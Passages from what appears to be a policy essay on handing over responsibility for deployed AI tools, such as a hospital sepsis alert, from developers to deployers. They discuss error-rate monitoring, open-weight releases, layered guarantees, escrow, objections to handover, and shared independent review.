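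Suppose it keeps 500 old records for this, and the current model makes serious mistakes in 1% of summaries. The company expects five mistakes and investigates if it finds ten or more. Chance alone would trigger a false alarm in about 3% of checks. But if an update doubled the error rate, the check would miss it almost half the time. With 2,000 records and a threshold of 29 mistakes, the company would detect nearly every doubling, with about the same rate of false alarms. At five minutes a summary, clinicians would need about 167 hours to grade all 2,000.

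A handover is harder still when the weights are openly released, because the developer does not know who has them. No recipient accepts the risk, and the developer cannot warn every user. It can publish a register with the weights, an address for reports and a mailing list for warnings, but it cannot count on anyone to keep A true. The developer should therefore assess the risk as if users will remove the safeguards and ignore the conditions, and release the weights only if that risk is acceptable. A hospital that downloads such a model should assume that it owns every risk from using it.

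When an agent contains parts from several suppliers, one supplier may rely on another's guarantee. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that visits patients' rooms. One layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules. A second checks whether the robot may work in its surroundings, and a third controls its movements. If each layer's guarantee holds with 99% probability, the probability that all three hold is at least 97%, however their failures are related. With ten such parts, it could be as low as 90%.

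These sums require a trustworthy probability for every part. The position paper by Bensalem and colleagues reports no trial, and it lists changes during deployment and systems of several agents as unsolved problems. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, could in principle link components in the same way, but its evaluation covers only individual ones. Whoever assembles the agent still has to test the parts together and answer for the combination. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) suggests recording each remaining assumption along with who agrees to answer for it.

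A developer that closes without warning leaves the deployer with a system that nobody can repair. The parties can prepare by depositing the software, the test records and the full register with a third party, which releases them if the company fails. These files will help only if the hospital can find someone who understands them. Until then, the tool may keep working while its surroundings stay the same, but they will probably change soon. If the records vendor updates its software four times a year, and each update has a 10% chance of breaking a condition of use, the chance of at least one break within a year is 34%.

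### Objections to handover

A developer could use a handover to escape liability. It might require nurses to examine every patient by hand each hour, then blame the hospital when they had not. On a ward of 30 patients, at five minutes each, this would take two and a half hours of work every hour. The right to refuse a risk partly addresses this problem, particularly if the agreement also says that accepting a condition does not excuse faults in the software. But a hospital that depends on its records vendor may sign whatever the vendor sends. The problem largely remains for such hospitals unless a regulator forbids conditions that the deployer cannot meet.

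Small deployers may also lack the staff to assess what they receive. Ranjbar, Brøgger and colleagues, several of whom work for the assurance company DNV, warn that hospitals may be poorly equipped to buy and manage AI safely. If a hospital had nine tools and reviewed each as thoroughly as in the Google DeepMind case, it would need 36 person-months, or three people for a year. Few hospitals could justify that. They could instead concentrate on the few risks that might kill someone and share the rest of the work with other hospitals. A hospital that cannot check even those few risks has not really accepted them and should not use the tool.

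Secrecy is a better reason to limit a handover than to refuse one. The hospital needs to know that the tool misses half of sepsis cases when readings are late, but it does not need the training data or the code. For evidence that must stay confidential, the reviewers of the Google DeepMind case recommend that a developer disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. A company may still fear lawsuits and therefore write less down, which would make the handover worse.

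The last objection is that when two parties own a risk, neither takes responsibility for it. This is a real danger because shared accountability is already common in US hospitals. In the sepsis register, the two sides share the record but have separate tasks. The senior night nurse is responsible for prompt entry, and the head of product safety is responsible for the software. The hospital has not finished the handover if it takes a committee to switch the tool off at three in the morning.

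### Independent reviewers and pooled monitoring

An independent reviewer could examine the company's assessment once for every hospital. Four person-months is about 80 working days, so if 40 hospitals shared the cost, each would pay for two days. A reviewer with access to confidential evidence could also see more than any customer. The Norwegian directorate has identified a need for a national resource to help validate AI systems, and such a resource could do similar work. But a central reviewer would not know local details, such as when night nurses enter their readings, so each hospital would still have to check its own conditions. A reviewer paid by the developer may also hesitate to report problems.

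Pooled monitoring is faster than one hospital's own checks and does not depend on the developer's goodwill. It would probably have found the ward-transfer fault, though only if someone had recorded changes of ward, but it cannot repair faults. For a tool with an active developer, both arrangements work best as additions to a handover. They matter more for open-weight models and for products whose developer has closed, because deployers then have nobody else to warn them.
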